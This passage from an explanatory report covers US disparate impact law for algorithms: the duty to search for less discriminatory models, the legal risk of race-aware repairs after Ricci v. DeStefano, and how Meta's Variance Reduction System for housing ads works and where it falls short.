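The more models a firm tries, the more likely it is to find one whose gap looks small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the firm measures each gap with an independent error of about 2 points. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 5 points. In tests on census data about income, Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random samples, chose the model with the smallest gap from as many as 100, and then measured it on fresh data. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gap fell by about one point and performance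 improved slightly. For logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap fell by 1.7 points but performance got worse. On the much smaller German credit data, no search produced a statistically significant reduction.

Even when a search worked, it often missed the model that turned out to have the smallest gap. One of the random forest searches picked that model only 37 percent of the time. A claimant could easily portray the rejected models as evidence of bad faith, even though the firm could not have known that one of them would do better.

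### Who should do the searching

In a US disparate impact case, the claimant normally has to present a less discriminatory alternative. Black et al. (2024) want firms to make a reasonable search for one themselves. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) bases this duty on the business necessity defense, since a model is hardly "necessary" if the firm could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

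Fagan would leave the burden with claimants, arguing that they are best placed to hold firms accountable if they can get the testing data. That data is hard to get, as the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* found when they asked for Workday's bias tests.

The firm should therefore search for alternatives before it uses the model, because it has the data and is already training and comparing models. A claimant should still be able to challenge the search by presenting a better alternative. If that alternative is a large improvement, the firm probably didn't look hard enough, because a model close to the best achievable result couldn't be improved by much. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the firm's past conduct by the data it had before deployment, and using everything learned since to decide what it should do next.

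A statistical test can also implicitly assign the burden of proof. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a test that assumes no less discriminatory model exists unless the data show otherwise. With little data, the test will usually fail to reject that assumption, which favors the firm. Lenders and employers often have incomplete data because they learn how people perform only after approving or hiring them.

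Some lenders already search for fairer models. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that their methods differ widely. A few train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that performs within 1 to 2 percent of the best. Interviewees complained that regulators had never told them exactly how to test. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports other working standards, such as accepting an alternative that performs within the original model's margin of error, or one that outperforms the firm's previous model. The second standard could allow a considerable loss of accuracy if the previous model was poor. Since the 2026 federal credit rule removed the effects test, lenders have had less reason to search for fairer models outside mortgage lending, except where state law still requires it.

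### When the repair itself uses race

An employer that repairs a model to help one racial group may face a disparate treatment claim from members of another. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates scored higher as a group than Black candidates. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a suit before it takes a race-based step to avoid one.

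The Court also said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. This supports the argument that choosing a model at the design stage differs from a quota. At that stage nobody has a score, the chosen formula treats applicants with the same inputs alike, and the employer doesn't fix how many people of each race will pass. By contrast, the admissions programs that the Court struck down in 2023 let universities count an applicant's race in that applicant's favor.

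The opposing view, which Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci* supports, is that choosing a model for its racial results is still a racial decision, and that some people lose a place they would have had under the other model. The Court reasoned similarly in the 2023 case, where it treated admissions as a competition in which an advantage for one applicant disadvantages another.

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, warn that courts may extend the reasoning in *Ricci* to AI. They imagine an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model and either retrains it on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They write that a court following *Ricci* could consider both responses discriminatory. They also point to *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court made it much harder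 to use the Voting Rights Act to justify drawing an election district by race, and focused the inquiry on present-day intentional discrimination.

*Callais* concerned election maps and did not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. Banks and colleagues acknowledge a narrower reading of *Ricci*, in which it mattered that the city discarded the test results after many firefighters had spent months preparing. They also note Pauline Kim's argument that correcting a model with data on race does not classify anyone by race and so should not face the strictest constitutional review.

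The risk therefore depends on how and when the developer uses race:

| Repair | Use of race | Legal risk in US hiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting an input that adds little accuracy | At most, in the audit that found it | Low |
| Averaging race out | In training, to stop it affecting scores | Uncertain, but the purpose is easy to defend |
| Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models before use | To compare the groups' results | Uncertain, with a good argument from *Ricci* |
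| Giving up accuracy to narrow a gap | To compare the groups' results | Higher |
| Discarding scores after seeing who passed | To change known results | High, as in *Ricci* |
| Setting a different cut-off for each race | In each person's decision | Title VII forbids it |

Many employers hire continuously, so they have no clear period before the test. An employer that retrains the hiring game in June because of its results in May is responding to known results, but it changes the rules only for people who have not yet played. If the employer leaves the May results alone, this is closer to designing a new test than to what New Haven did. Changing the game to fix a problem for people with the cognitive condition carries even less legal risk under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

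### Facebook's housing advertisements

Facebook's system for delivering advertisements is one of the few systems that have been corrected under a court's supervision. The US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, on June 21, 2022, and the court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to decide which users saw housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also had to stop using a tool that found audiences for housing advertisers and build a system it called the Variance Reduction System.

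The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give its formula:

variance = ½ Σ | eligible share − delivered share |

The sum is over the groups. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads recently shown to people who fit the advertiser's targeting, and its delivered share is its share of the times this ad was shown. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent but women have a delivered share of 60 percent, the variance is 10 percent.

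Advertisers compete in an automatic auction each time an ad can be shown. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for the ad's quality. The Variance Reduction System raises or lowers the bid so that groups that have been shown the ad too rarely see it more often. It does not change the estimated chance, so it offsets the effect of any proxy in that estimate without removing the proxy.

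The part of Meta's system that adjusts bids doesn't receive any user's race or sex. It receives the latest variance and a list of numbers summarizing the user, and predicts which adjustment will reduce the variance. This can work only if those numbers contain some information about race and sex, so Meta's correction also depends on a learned proxy.

In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed that, of the housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7 percent had to have a variance of no more than 10 percent by sex, and 81 percent had to meet the same limit by estimated race. An outside reviewer paid by Meta checked the calculations using totals that Meta supplied. Meta announced in 2023 that the reviewer had found it in compliance, and it extended the system to job and credit advertisements (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

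Meeting the targets did not necessarily give more people a chance to see the advertisements. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman can have zero variance. Meta could also reduce variance by showing an advertisement less often to the group that had seen it most, without showing it more to anyone else. And an advertisement with 1,000 showings counted as much toward the targets as one with a million, so Meta could have concentrated on small campaigns.

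Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running pairs of identical advertisements, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. They then split the budget between demographic groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary to reduce the disparity.

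The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to a Justice Department letter to the court, after which Meta could keep the system but would not have to. The federal government had little reason to seek a renewal, since the April 2025 executive order told agencies to reconsider court settlements based on disparate impact. A similar settlement today could also face the objection that Banks and colleagues describe, because the Meta settlement's targets measured success by race and sex.
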